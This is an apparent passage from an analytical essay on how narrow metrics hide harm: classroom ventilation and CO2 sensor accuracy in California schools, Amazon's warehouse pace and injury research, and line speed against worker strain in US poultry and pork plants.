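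The comparison somewhat favors the newer sensors, because researchers bought them new and looked after them, while the earlier survey tested sensors as building managers had left them. No survey of installed sensors on that scale seems to have followed. California's rule had hardly changed by 2019. It still allowed an error of 75 ppm and relied on a five-year certificate from the manufacturer. Chan and colleagues advised checking sensors shortly after installation as well.

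Some CO2 sensor designs can drift substantially in five years. *Evaluation of Low-Cost CO2 Sensors Using Reference Instruments and Standard Gases* reports that a carefully calibrated indoor instrument was accurate to within a few ppm, but its readings drifted downward by about 0.09 ppm a day. That is about 33 ppm a year, and at the same rate it would be more than 160 ppm over five years.

Self-calibration can correct such drift, but only in rooms that air out, because the sensor treats the lowest carbon dioxide level it has recorded over some days or weeks as that of outdoor air. Chan and colleagues note that in some classrooms carbon dioxide does not fall below 1,000 ppm overnight. A self-calibrating sensor in such a room could treat stale air as fresh and read hundreds of ppm too low, even though these are the rooms that most need more ventilation.

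In *Low-Cost CO2 Sensors*, Honan, Garvey and colleagues (2026) placed 23 calibrated sensors side by side in an Irish office and classroom. The sensors typically differed from the group's median by only about 18 ppm, which is encouraging, although this comparison could not reveal an error that all 23 shared. The researchers also complain that many classroom studies still don't calibrate their sensors or don't describe how they did it. A school that buys a good sensor today and checks it can probably trust the reading, but much less is known about the accuracy of sensors already installed.

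### Fresh air and absence in California schools

Mendell, Eliseeva and colleagues (2013), in *Association of classroom ventilation with reduced illness absence*, studied whether ventilation affects children's health. They put sensors in 162 classrooms of eight- to eleven-year-olds in 28 schools across three California districts with different climates. For two school years they recorded carbon dioxide every five minutes and collected daily counts of children absent through illness. They expected more absence in stuffier rooms because respiratory viruses would build up in the air.

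California required 7.1 L/s of outdoor air per person in classrooms. The median fell short in all three districts, though only just in one of them:

| District | Median outdoor air (L/s per person) | Illness absence per extra L/s | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast | 7.0 | 1.2% lower | Yes |
| Bay Area | 5.1 | 1.5% lower | No |
| Central Valley | 2.6 | 1.0% lower | No |
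| All three combined | – | 1.6% lower | Yes |

Air-conditioned classrooms got a median of 2.8 L/s of fresh air, compared with 6.0 L/s in classrooms that relied on windows. All the Central Valley classrooms had air conditioning. People there probably kept the windows shut and used air conditioners that cooled the air well but brought in little from outside.

The researchers discarded their outdoor carbon dioxide readings because the sensors were unstable, and assumed 400 ppm everywhere instead. They noticed the fault because many of the values were impossible. A building manager is less likely to notice a sensor that is off by 200 ppm, because its readings can still look plausible. The researchers also calculated ventilation from each day's peak indoor level, assuming that the level had stopped rising. If it had not, their method overstated the ventilation.

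The published rates also seem to contain another error. Mendell and colleagues say they assumed each child gives off 0.0043 L/s of carbon dioxide. At the South Coast district's median peak of 1,140 ppm, that gives 5.8 L/s of outdoor air, but they report 7.0. Their other medians are too high by about the same proportion, as if they had used an adult's output of about 0.0052. If 0.0043 is the right figure, the classrooms got about a sixth less outdoor air than the table shows.

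The percentages for absence are relative, and the effect on any one class is small. On an average day roughly 2.3% of the children were off sick, which in a class of 30 adds up to about 124 days of absence over a 180-day school year. One extra L/s per person would prevent about two of those days.

Three things weaken the case that the air was responsible:

- **No experiment.** The researchers did not change the ventilation, so classrooms with more air may have differed in other ways. They adjusted for class size, grade, sex and the share of children in the school-lunch programme, but two schools can differ in much else.
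- **The combined estimate.** It is larger than the estimate for any single district. Part of it therefore probably comes from comparing districts with one another, and those differ in climate and population. The separate figures of 1.0–1.5% are safer, but only the South Coast result was statistically significant. The other two districts supplied less data.
- **Timing.** The researchers expected ventilation over the previous seven days to predict absence best, since most common respiratory infections appear within a week. Instead the link tended to get stronger as they averaged over longer periods, up to 21 days. A longer average is less noisy, which may be the reason. But it also reflects the permanent character of a room more closely, and so does anything else that is permanently different about that room or its pupils.

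Other research gives the finding some support. In a 2017 review by Fisk, four of five studies found significantly lower absence with better ventilation. An effect of this size is plausible, but establishing it would take an experiment, which Fisk and colleagues recommended in 2012.

### What meeting the standard would be worth

California pays school districts according to attendance, so a sick child costs the district money. Mendell and colleagues estimated that raising the average classroom from 4 L/s per person to the required 7.1 would cut illness absence by 3.4%. This was a cautious figure, since 1.6% per L/s would give about 5%. Across the state, districts would gain $33 million a year in funding and pay $4 million more for energy. (The 2012 report on the same project gives $4.0 million in one place and $6.2 million in another.)

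These calculations assume that the association is causal, but a district does not need to be certain of this to benefit financially. If energy costs $4 million, the district would break even if the true effect on attendance were about an eighth of the estimate. With the higher energy figure, the effect would need to be about a fifth of the estimate.

The $33 million would be a transfer from the state to the districts, not a gain for California as a whole. The public benefit is fewer sick children and time saved for their parents. Berkeley Lab's *More fresh air in classrooms means fewer absences* (2013) estimates that families would save about $80 million a year in caregiving, twenty times the lower energy figure.

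### Why new equipment under-delivers

For *Ventilation Rates in California Classrooms* (2020), Chan, Li and colleagues visited 104 classrooms in 11 schools that had replaced their old ventilation units within the previous three years. They found most of the schools through a state programme that subsidized upgrades if the projected savings justified the investment. They measured carbon dioxide in each room for four weeks and inspected the equipment.

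The average was 5.2 L/s per person, and only about 15% of the classrooms with usable data met the standard of 7. That is still better than the 3.5 L/s average of the air-conditioned rooms in the earlier study. The inspectors found at least one fault in 51% of the rooms:

- In 22 rooms someone had set the fan to "auto", so it ran only when the room needed heating or cooling.
- Six rooms had units that were unsuited to classrooms. They brought in an average of 17 L/s for the whole room, when 30 children and a teacher need about 225.
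- Three units had ventilation parts that nobody had wired up, and seven others had wiring or settings that kept the outdoor-air damper shut.
- Thirty of the 100 filters that the inspectors could examine were due for replacement or past it.

Rooms without a visible fault averaged 6.1 L/s, also below the standard. The inspectors did not measure airflow in every room, so they may have missed some wrong damper settings.

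Carbon dioxide sensors in the earlier survey erred in both directions, but the faults in these schools nearly all reduced the supply of fresh air. Installers probably make mistakes of every kind, and the ones that leave a room too cold get reported within a day. A shut damper leaves the heating working and saves energy, so a programme that looked for savings would not have counted it against a project. According to interviews with the schools' facilities staff, the poor ventilation had largely gone undetected.

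Some schools may reduce ventilation on purpose. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Batterman and colleagues in which only 22% of 37 new or renovated classrooms met recommended minimum ventilation rates. Cost-saving measures, such as blocking the outdoor-air damper, were part of the reason.

In 25 of the 104 rooms, the equipment controlled ventilation by carbon dioxide and reported the readings to the facilities staff. The only fault inspectors found in these rooms was one dirty filter. This suggests that even an imperfect sensor helps when someone checks its readings. However, all 25 rooms were in two districts with full-time energy managers who had overseen the installation, so the managers may explain the result. The researchers estimated from each day's peak that ventilation in these rooms still averaged only 5.4 L/s.

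### Split budgets

The costs and benefits of ventilating classrooms fall on different people. A facilities manager who opens the dampers raises the energy bill, and her superiors probably judge her partly by that bill. The extra attendance money goes to the district, where it looks like any other funding. Parents save the most, but they have no say over the dampers and probably don't know that their child's classroom is poorly ventilated.

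Districts also leave their own money uncollected, which an externality like the parents' loss cannot explain. A superintendent whose accounts showed a $33 million gain from $4 million of ventilation would presumably pay for it. The accounts don't show this because the attendance office counts sick children without knowing why they are sick. Meeting the ventilation standard would prevent about four of the 124 days of absence in a class of 30, and one bad influenza season could hide a change that small. Mendell and colleagues detected the effect in the South Coast district with two years of readings from 59 classrooms, but they could not rule out chance in the other two districts, which supplied less data.

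Measuring the air in every classroom would reveal part of the problem. Botana Martinez, Fabian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the first U.S. school districts with real-time indoor environmental quality*, interviewed 13 staff members in five large American districts that were among the first to install real-time sensors widely. The staff found the readings useful, but eight described the volume and complexity of the data as an obstacle. Several said their district had nobody assigned to analyse it. One said a few colleagues had the skills, but "It is not their job." Some also reported faulty or badly calibrated sensors.

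Districts can have reasons not to measure at all. One staff member said leaders elsewhere might prefer not to know about problems they could not afford to fix. Another said some principals feared that bad readings would drive families to other schools. A bad reading embarrasses a principal who has no money for repairs, so a district that wants honest measurements probably has to fund repairs along with them.

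In one of the five districts, readings from the area served by a newly bought unit showed that its design was wrong. With that evidence, the staff easily got it replaced.

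## Treating an input as free: work pace in warehouses

Amazon's safety researchers had records on hundreds of thousands of warehouse workers, far more data than the school staff who got their ventilation unit replaced. But when the researchers recommended easing the pace of work, senior managers mostly refused. Much of the public evidence comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee on health and labour (HELP), under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The workers had volunteered to talk, so their accounts can't show how common an experience is. The internal documents are better evidence, though Amazon withheld many that the committee asked for.

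### How Amazon sets the pace

In Amazon's older fulfilment centres, where it stores goods and packs orders, workers walk along the shelves to fetch items. In its robotic centres, low wheeled robots carry tall shelving units to workers standing at workstations. Pickers take ordered items off the shelves and stowers put new stock on them. The robots save workers a lot of walking, but walking was also a break from reaching and lifting. Carrier Management (2020), summarizing an investigation by the news organization Reveal, reports that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in the older centres and as many as 400 in the robotic ones.

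Amazon tracks workers' "rate", the number of items they handle per hour, and their "takt time", the gap between one scan and the next, according to the Senate HELP Committee. Workers in robotic centres reported hourly targets of up to 450 items for picking and 350 for stowing. Some who sealed small packages by machine had a target of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, which adds up to 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. One worker had to keep his takt time to an average of 13 seconds, and the time he spent stretching or in the toilet counted against him.

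"Unknown idle time" is time when the software records no work and the worker has no accepted reason. One man had 48 minutes of it in a morning and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

Each week Amazon compares people who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline that can end in dismissal. There is always a slowest 5%, however fast everyone works, so no fixed speed guarantees that a worker will avoid discipline. In 2020, however, the rule flagged only workers at half their expected rate or less, and the committee could not establish whether Amazon kept that condition.

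Amazon denies having fixed quotas and says it does not require specific speeds or targets. It told the committee that speed-related discipline applies to only a minority of fulfilment-centre workers, that it begins after 160 hours on the job, and that dismissals are very rare. The targets vary by site, season and job, so "fixed" may be the wrong word. But in a 2020 letter to Congress, Amazon described "target performance expectations", and California's definition of a quota covers any speed that a worker must meet or risk a penalty.

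### Why strain looks free

The wage cost of picking an item is simple to calculate:

wage cost per item = hourly wage ÷ items per hour

Amazon says its full-time operations workers earn an average base wage of about $23 an hour. At that wage, raising the pace from 216 to 350 items an hour cuts the wage cost of each pick from 10.6 cents to 6.6 cents, a saving that shows up in scanner data the same day.

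The faster pace also puts more strain on the picker's body, but no instrument at the workstation measures it. A sore back may take months to develop, and by then she may have changed jobs. A manager judged on items per hour therefore has a reason to treat strain as a free input, much as an office manager judged on the energy bill has a reason to cut the supply of fresh air. Economists have a more general theory of what happens when an employer rewards one task among several.

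Strain on workers costs Amazon some money, because it pays for compensation claims and for replacing people who leave, but workers bear much of the cost. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) reports a survey in which more than two thirds of Amazon's US warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion. People in pain may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower. Unpaid leave costs the company no wages, and a worker who rests at home may never report an injury.

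Amazon has safety rules, such as using a step stool to reach high shelves, but following them takes time. If a worker's target doesn't allow for that time, the worker has to choose between following the rule and meeting the target. Several workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they skipped the stool because fetching it would slow them down. Factories that added a rest allowance to their production targets had recognized this problem decades earlier.

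### Project Soteria

In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the total injury rate at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below its 2019 level. Amazon set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and examined 42 factors that might affect injuries.

That spring, Amazon had stopped disciplining people for slow work and, for about two months, had let them take unlimited unpaid time off. Soteria concluded that both changes reduced injuries. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury. At some centres, a worker's injury risk doubled after a first warning for slowness.

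These figures do not prove that the policies caused the fall. A picker with a sore shoulder may slow down and get a warning before she reports the injury, even if the warning did not contribute to it. Someone with more time off can rest a strain at home without reporting it. The pandemic also changed much else. But the findings were a good reason for a trial, and the team made modest requests to keep the pause in discipline while it studied the effects and to test flexible time off at some sites.

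Senior managers turned down both requests. They asked instead for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". These managers had the information, so it is debatable whether to call the result a badly specified objective or a deliberate choice. The team's new task amounted to:

maximize items per hour, subject to injury likelihood ≤ a chosen threshold

The team set the threshold for pickers at the existing level of injuries. That limit does nothing to reduce current injuries, and it lets managers use any improvement in safety to raise the pace. Soteria calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without an increase in injuries. To achieve that, Amazon would have to fill every position, increase unpaid time off by more than 600% and issue many more warnings. The last condition is odd, since the same report linked warnings to injuries. The committee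 found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

The committee overstates its case when it writes that nothing shows Amazon adopted any of Soteria's recommendations. By the committee's own account, the Soteria team proposed in August 2020 disciplining only the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon made that change in October, though it later returned to 5%.

Soteria's most encouraging result came from a 2021 trial at a warehouse in Washington state. Pickers there spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains and damaged joints, fell by half. Picking speed dropped at first from 300 to 260 items an hour, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. The trial covered only one site for about three months, so there may have been too few injuries for a precise estimate. But if the result held elsewhere, Amazon could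 prevent many injuries with little or no lasting loss of speed.

Marketplace (2020) reports that federal safety officials recommended job rotation and an extra break soon after the robots arrived, and that Amazon tried rotation but did not introduce it across its network. The company has since said that some sites rotate workers. Some workers told the committee that managers apply the programme inconsistently, or move people only between the jobs with the most strain injuries.

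### The argument over frailty

In 2022 Soteria again linked speed to recorded injuries, this time among pickers and stowers in robotic centres. It suggested a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelving unit arrived. Amazon's head of workplace safety had asked Core AI, a second team made up of economists, engineers and scientists, to audit Soteria's work. Core AI reported no statistically significant evidence that speed caused injuries. In its data, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty", which it defined as an "intrinsic likelihood of injury".

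This may be partly true, since fit people can probably work faster and get hurt less. But a given person may still be more likely to get hurt when she speeds up. Suppose a strong worker's yearly risk of injury is 2% at 200 items an hour and 3% at 250, while a weaker worker's is 5% at 100 and 7% at 150. Speeding up raises the risk for both, yet a comparison of fast workers with slow ones would show that the fast ones are safer.

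Core AI acknowledged much of this. According to a passage of its report quoted by the Senate HELP Committee, the data did not follow individual workers over time, so some may have been slow because they were already hurt. The team also had no data on the rates Amazon expected, and it conceded that workers with high targets might rush and injure themselves.

Amazon says Core AI's work exposed flaws in Soteria's methods. Austin Nichols, a member of the Core AI team, testified that Soteria had not properly accounted for other factors, and he disputed its finding that the pause in discipline reduced injuries. These are reasonable criticisms. The committee responds that Core AI's report examined only the proposal to slow the robots. The report also came two years after senior managers rejected the first recommendations, and the concern they stated then was about productivity rather than statistics.

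Other evidence on speed is suggestive at best. A third Amazon team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic centres but a weak one, or none, in several other parts of the business. *Failure to Deliver*, a May 2025 report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, counted 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Amazon's 2024 Prime Day sale, up from 770 the week before. More people working longer hours would raise the count even if the pace of work stayed the same.

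Amazon could have largely settled the dispute by slowing the shelves at some randomly chosen workstations and comparing injuries there with those at other workstations. Core AI advised against Soteria's pilot, and Amazon dropped it. The company instead tried holding short safety meetings every two weeks, rather than every four, for workers in their first six months, and concluded that this reduced recorded strain injuries.

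### Project Elderwand

Another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, studied pickers' backs in about 2021. It estimated that cumulative pressure on the lower back passes the recommended level between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. The upper figure is about 216 picks an hour over nine hours of actual work. Pickers averaged 2,398 per shift, and at some sites they exceeded 3,000. The team also estimated that injury risk rises by 0.7–0.9% with each additional 100 picks, so there is no sharp point at which the danger begins.

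According to the Senate HELP Committee, Elderwand expected a limit of 1,940 to cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That number is suspiciously familiar:

(2,398 − 1,940) ÷ 2,398 = 19.1%

The estimated reduction in risk equals the percentage by which the average number of picks would fall, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. The team's other figure, 0.7–0.9% per hundred picks, implies a much smaller reduction of 3–4% for 458 fewer picks. The committee reports both figures without noting the difference.

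Elderwand proposed using workstation software to enforce the limit by making people take breaks when they worked too fast. It first planned a test of how this would disrupt operations, and acknowledged that the test would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon's lawyers told the committee that the tool "did not work effectively". An Amazon witness said the software couldn't enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. Amazon says it chose other ways to reduce the strain. The committee replies that Amazon could simply have lowered its targets.

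A strict limit would have been expensive. A hundred full-time pickers at $23 an hour earn about $4.6 million a year, and 19% of that is roughly $880,000. Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, and 57% of the company's recorded injuries were musculoskeletal disorders, so a hundred workers would have about 3.7 such injuries a year. Even if the limit prevented 19.1% of them, the cost would be

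$880,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $1.25 million per recorded injury prevented

The true cost is probably lower, because pickers are likely to have more strain injuries than the average worker and many strains are never officially logged. Rotation should cost much less than enforced rest, since the picker does other useful work. Amazon's refusal to adopt this limit is therefore easier to defend than its slowness to adopt rotation.

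### Treating and recording injuries

Federal rules require employers to record an injury if it needs more than first aid or leads to days off or restricted work. Many Amazon warehouses have first-aid rooms, which the company usually staffs with emergency technicians or athletic trainers. The Senate HELP Committee accuses the staff of delaying referrals to doctors. One worker fell when a mat slid from under her. The first-aid staff gave her ibuprofen and sent her back to work, and an outside clinic later diagnosed a strained hip. Four months after the fall, a specialist found a dislocated joint at the base of her spine and several bulging discs.

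A company that wants a low recordable injury rate has a reason to treat injuries in-house. One safety specialist told the committee that staff were supposed to do everything they could to keep workers from seeing a doctor. A 2022 training slide seems to recommend giving an injured worker lighter tasks only on the day of the injury, which would not count as restricted work under the rules. The committee treats the slide as advice to use a loophole but concedes that the effect on the records may have been inadvertent.

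Federal inspectors provide firmer evidence that Amazon failed to record some injuries. In 2022 they found that it had not recorded 11 injuries over a month and a half at a New York warehouse. At a Texas warehouse, Amazon had classed only 7% of 476 injuries as recordable, and inspectors suspected that it should have recorded more. The committee counted at least 20 facilities with record-keeping violations since 2022.

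The committee also points out that Amazon logs more injuries than it reports. At one type of non-robotic centre, the company logged more than 18,000 musculoskeletal disorders between 2018 and 2020 and classed 5,775 as recordable. This is weaker evidence, because Amazon says it logs every minor injury. The company calls the record-keeping violations "one-off clerical errors" and denies that it discourages workers from reporting injuries or seeking outside treatment. Whatever the reason for the omissions, Amazon's official injury rate is probably somewhat too low.

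### Robots and two kinds of injury

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), an independent study, used yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020 to examine how robots affected workers. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that a severe injury is one that makes someone miss work, such as a broken bone. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive-motion problems, which often put a worker on lighter duties rather than off work.

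An earlier version, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, lists the method as "difference-in-differences-in-differences". Its basic step is

effect = change in injuries with robots − change in injuries without robots

This subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed injuries everywhere at once, such as a new company policy. The third difference repeats the subtraction for another comparison that robots should affect less, then subtracts that result as well. The method can still mislead if robotic centres changed in some other way that the comparisons miss, such as hiring younger staff.

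Burtch and colleagues attribute part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University, workers in robotic centres found the work less exhausting than in older centres, but some described picking targets two to three times as high and said the repetition burned them out.

Whether the robots made warehouses safer depends on how the two kinds of injury compare. In 2020, about 40% of the injuries Amazon recorded at its US warehouse and delivery sites caused lost time. With that mix, 100 injuries at a centre without robots would become:

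- severe: 40 × 0.60 = 24
- non-severe: 60 × 1.77 ≈ 106

The total rises from 100 to 130, with 16 fewer severe injuries and 46 more non-severe ones. The robots therefore reduce harm overall only if a severe injury is at least about three times as bad as a non-severe one. A broken hip surely is, but a clean fracture can heal in weeks, and a repetitive strain that never causes a missed day of work can hurt for years.

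Simpler comparisons of sites with and without robots conflict. OnLabor cites the union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at other sites. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that when Reveal published a similar finding that year, Amazon disputed the "serious injury" label and said that the recovery time it grants had inflated the numbers. Amazon says that in 2022 both recordable and lost-time injuries were less common at its robotic sites. Those sites may have improved by then. But raw comparisons are unreliable whichever type of site they favour, because the robots mostly handle small goods while many other centres handle bulky ones.

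### Amazon's figures and the unions' figures

The union coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker either misses work or moves to light duty. Amazon reserves "most serious" for injuries that cause lost time. The figures that the Strategic Organizing Center compiled from Amazon's and other employers' reports to federal regulators show how much depends on this choice:

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | All Amazon sites, 2020 | All Amazon sites, 2024 | Amazon warehouses, 2024 | Other companies' warehouses, 2024 |
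|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | about 1.5 |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | about 1.5 |
| Other recordable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |

Amazon's warehouses have a lower rate of injuries that cause lost time than their competitors, but more than three times the rate of injuries that put workers on light duty. Some of Amazon's improvement in lost time may come from milder injuries, and some from giving injured people light work instead of sending them home. Light duty may be better for a worker than unpaid leave, but she has still been injured.

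Amazon and the unions also measure from different years. Amazon reports that its recordable injury rate in US warehousing fell by 39% from 2019 to 2025, including a 16% fall in 2025 alone. In 2019 the rate was about 9 per 100, its highest in several years. The unions measure from 2020, when the pandemic pushed the rate down to 6.6, and found a fall of only about 10% by 2024. In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025, which the unions take to mean 3.3 per 100. If the company's percentages for 2025 apply to the 2024 rates, the overall rate is now about 5, an improvement but still well above the target.

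The quarrel over comparison groups is easier to settle. Amazon compares its warehouses with the official average for warehouses of 1,000 or more employees, which was 5.4 injuries per 100 workers in 2023. The Senate HELP Committee objects that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses are that large. Amazon also employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so it is largely comparing itself with itself. If its large warehouses had twice the injury rate of everyone else's, the average would be

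0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 times the others' rate

Amazon would then appear only 11% worse than average (2 ÷ 1.8).

The committee and the unions compare Amazon with all other companies' warehouses, which had 3.7 injuries per 100 workers in both 2023 and 2024. This avoids the circularity but mixes large fulfilment centres with small storage depots, where the work may be quite different. It would be fairer to compare Amazon's 168 large warehouses with the 87 that other companies ran in 2023. Until someone does that, the unions' comparison is the more informative of the two, though some of the gap may reflect building size.

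### Quota laws and penalties

The Senate HELP Committee counted four states that had passed warehouse quota laws by late 2024. These laws require employers to tell workers what their quotas are and what can happen if they miss them. California's law also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety law. In June 2024, California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas, and the company repeated that it had no fixed quotas. The committee recommended a similar federal law and a federal standard on strain injuries.

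Disclosure lets a picker know what speed her employer expects, but it does not slow her down. A ban on unsafe quotas does limit pace, but enforcing it for strain injuries requires showing that a particular pace causes harm. Soteria and Core AI reached different conclusions on that question. Washington state cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 for unsafe warehouse conditions. Amazon appealed, and the agency that heard the case overturned the citations in 2024. The state said it planned to appeal that decision.

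Federal fines are cheap to pay. The maximum for a serious violation in 2024 was just over $16,000. Over two years, regulators proposed less than $300,000 in fines for more than 50 violations at Amazon, or about 40 cents for each of its US warehouse workers. In December 2024, the US Department of Labor settled its ergonomics cases against the company. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and to apply measures against strain injuries across its US warehouses, a commitment that could matter far more than the fine.

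Amazon's recordable injury rate fell in 2025, the first full year after the settlement, but it had also fallen in each of the three previous years, and the company was spending heavily on new equipment. Its national figures combine states that have quota laws with states that don't, so they can't show whether the laws helped. Federal regulators publish injury records for individual warehouses, which would let researchers compare sites in the two groups of states before and after each law took effect.

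## Choosing the wrong safety measure: line speed and injury rates

When a workplace hurts people because it measures only output, adding a safety measure may help, depending on what it measures. American regulators, unions and meat companies have argued for years about how fast slaughter lines may run, but line speed is a poor guide to the strain on workers. Injury rates can also be misleading. BP's Texas City refinery had low injury rates before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

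### The speed limit in chicken plants

In a chicken plant, workers hang live birds on a moving chain of shackles. The birds pass along the evisceration line, where the plant removes their organs and a government inspector looks at each carcass. After the carcasses go through a chiller, other workers rehang them, cut them apart, trim the meat and pack it.

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, limits the line to 140 birds a minute in plants that use its newest inspection system for chickens. It set the limit to protect consumers by giving the inspector time to check every bird. Unions have also defended it as a protection for workers, since a faster line brings more birds to hang and cut. FSIS has let some plants run at up to 175 birds a minute. According to its *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026),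 these plants produced a third of the country's young chickens in 2024.

In 2020 the meatpackers' union sued, arguing that FSIS had allowed the faster lines without considering worker safety. The agency then paid a team from the University of California, San Francisco, to study this. FSIS had never required plants to measure strain before speeding up their lines, so the team could not compare strain before and after. The plants also could not run at two speeds for the researchers. *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared 11 plants, whose lines ran at about 140 to 175 birds a minute. The team surveyed 1,047 workers, filmed 480 of them and put sensors on the forearms of 277 to record how hard their muscles worked.

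From the films and sensors they calculated a score for each worker's risk of strain in the hand, wrist and elbow:

strain score = peak hand force ÷ highest acceptable force at that level of hand activity

The force scale runs from 0 to 10, where 10 is a person's full strength. The acceptable limit falls as hand activity rises, and a worker's score is the force exerted divided by that limit. At a fairly low level of activity the limit is 3.9, so a worker who exerts 7.8 scores 2. The researchers called any score above 1 high risk. In an earlier study of 4,321 manufacturing workers, those who scored above 1 developed carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful compression of a nerve in the wrist, twice as often as the least exposed workers.

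The researchers compared these scores with two measures of pace. One was the speed of the evisceration line. The other was the piece rate, the number of birds or parts that one worker handles per minute. (In these studies it has nothing to do with how the plant pays her.)

| Group | Average strain score | p-value against the slowest group |
|---|---|---|
| Lines up to 145 birds a minute | 1.4 | – |
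| Lines between 145 and 175 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| Lines at 175 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| Low piece rate for the job | 1.1 | – |
| Medium piece rate | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| High piece rate | 1.3 | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if pace made no real difference. Piece rate predicted strain, but line speed did not, and the risk was about as high in the slower plants as in the faster ones. According to the study's summary, 81% of the workers were at high risk (one passage has 83%).

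The contrast between the two measures is less sharp than the p-values suggest. The study's margins of error allow for a true difference of up to about 0.2 between the fastest and slowest plants, nearly as much as the 0.24 difference between high and low piece rates. The study also covered only eleven plants, which may differ in equipment, bird size and many other ways.

The link between piece rate and strain is also partly built into the score, which rises with hand movements, because a worker who handles more birds makes more of them. Piece rate did not predict reported pain. Moderate to severe arm pain in the past year affected 41% of workers with a low piece rate, 43% with a medium one and 40% with a high one. The study therefore linked piece rate to a calculated risk of injury, but not to injuries themselves. These figures don't rule out harm from a fast pace, because people who could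 not bear the work had probably quit. Staff turnover at the plants that disclosed it averaged 86% in 2023.

### Why a faster line need not mean faster hands

The gap between line speed and strain comes down to a division:

piece rate = birds per minute on the line ÷ workers who share them

Four workers on a line running at 140 birds a minute handle 35 each. If the plant raises the speed to 175, each handles about 44, unless the plant adds a fifth worker, which keeps the number at 35. The plant could also keep the line at 140 and cut the crew to three. Each worker would then handle about 47, more than four workers would on the faster line, and the plant would still be within the speed limit.

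The researchers found that the lines where workers hang live birds moved 22% faster in the fastest plants than in the slowest, but had 28% more people on them. So each worker hung about 26 birds a minute in the fast plants and 28 in the slow ones, and the average strain score was 1.2 in both. The researchers calculated that each worker should hang no more than about 20 birds a minute to bring the score down to 1. By that standard, both the fast and slow plants needed a little over one more person per line.

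A plant with a fast official line speed can also run a later stage more slowly. Where workers rehang chilled birds, lines ran at about 100 birds a minute in the plants with the fastest official speeds, compared with 113 in the slowest. A plant that eviscerates more birds can send them to additional lines or run a longer shift, so the official line speed may describe only the stage where birds are inspected.

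Extra staff did not offset line speed in every job. Harris-Adamson and colleagues report that the faster plants had more workers cutting breasts, shoulders and tenders, but not enough to bring piece rates down to the level of the slower plants. These jobs are among the most strenuous in the plant. Claims that staffing cancels out line speed usually omit this exception.

A plant has a financial reason not to hire when it speeds up the line. If a station with four workers goes from 140 to 175 birds a minute, its labour cost per bird falls by a fifth, but hiring one more worker would leave that cost unchanged.

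### The pork plants

The pork plant study had a better design because the plants could change speed. In *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025) visited six plants permitted to exceed the usual limit of 1,106 hogs an hour. Each plant ran for several days at 1,106 and several days at its faster speed, up to 300 hogs an hour higher. The team measured most of the workers at both speeds. Comparing workers with themselves removes differences in age, strength and experience, which could have distorted the poultry results.

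Faster lines raised the strain score at one plant, lowered it at another and made no significant difference at the other four. The two plants with opposite results ran at nearly the same speeds. When the line sped up, 27% of workers at the first plant moved from low risk to high and 3% moved from high to low. At the second plant, 9% moved to high risk and 24% to low.

Harris-Adamson and colleagues think staffing explains much of the difference, since managers could add people when the line sped up, and the two plants added them in different places. The plant where risk fell also had some of the lowest piece rates and a strong programme run by trained ergonomists. Even there, about 20% of workers were at high risk, compared with 46% across all six plants. Each additional item handled per minute raised a worker's odds of being at high risk by 7%.

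In the pork plants, the odds that a worker reported moderate to severe arm pain were 31% higher for every additional 100 hogs an hour, which counts against the idea that speed is harmless. If 43% of workers report such pain at one speed, that corresponds to about 50% on a line running 100 hogs an hour faster. The survey asked about the previous twelve months, so the result probably reflects differences between plants more than the effect of a few days at each speed, and the six plants could differ in many ways besides line speed.

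### How each side read the studies

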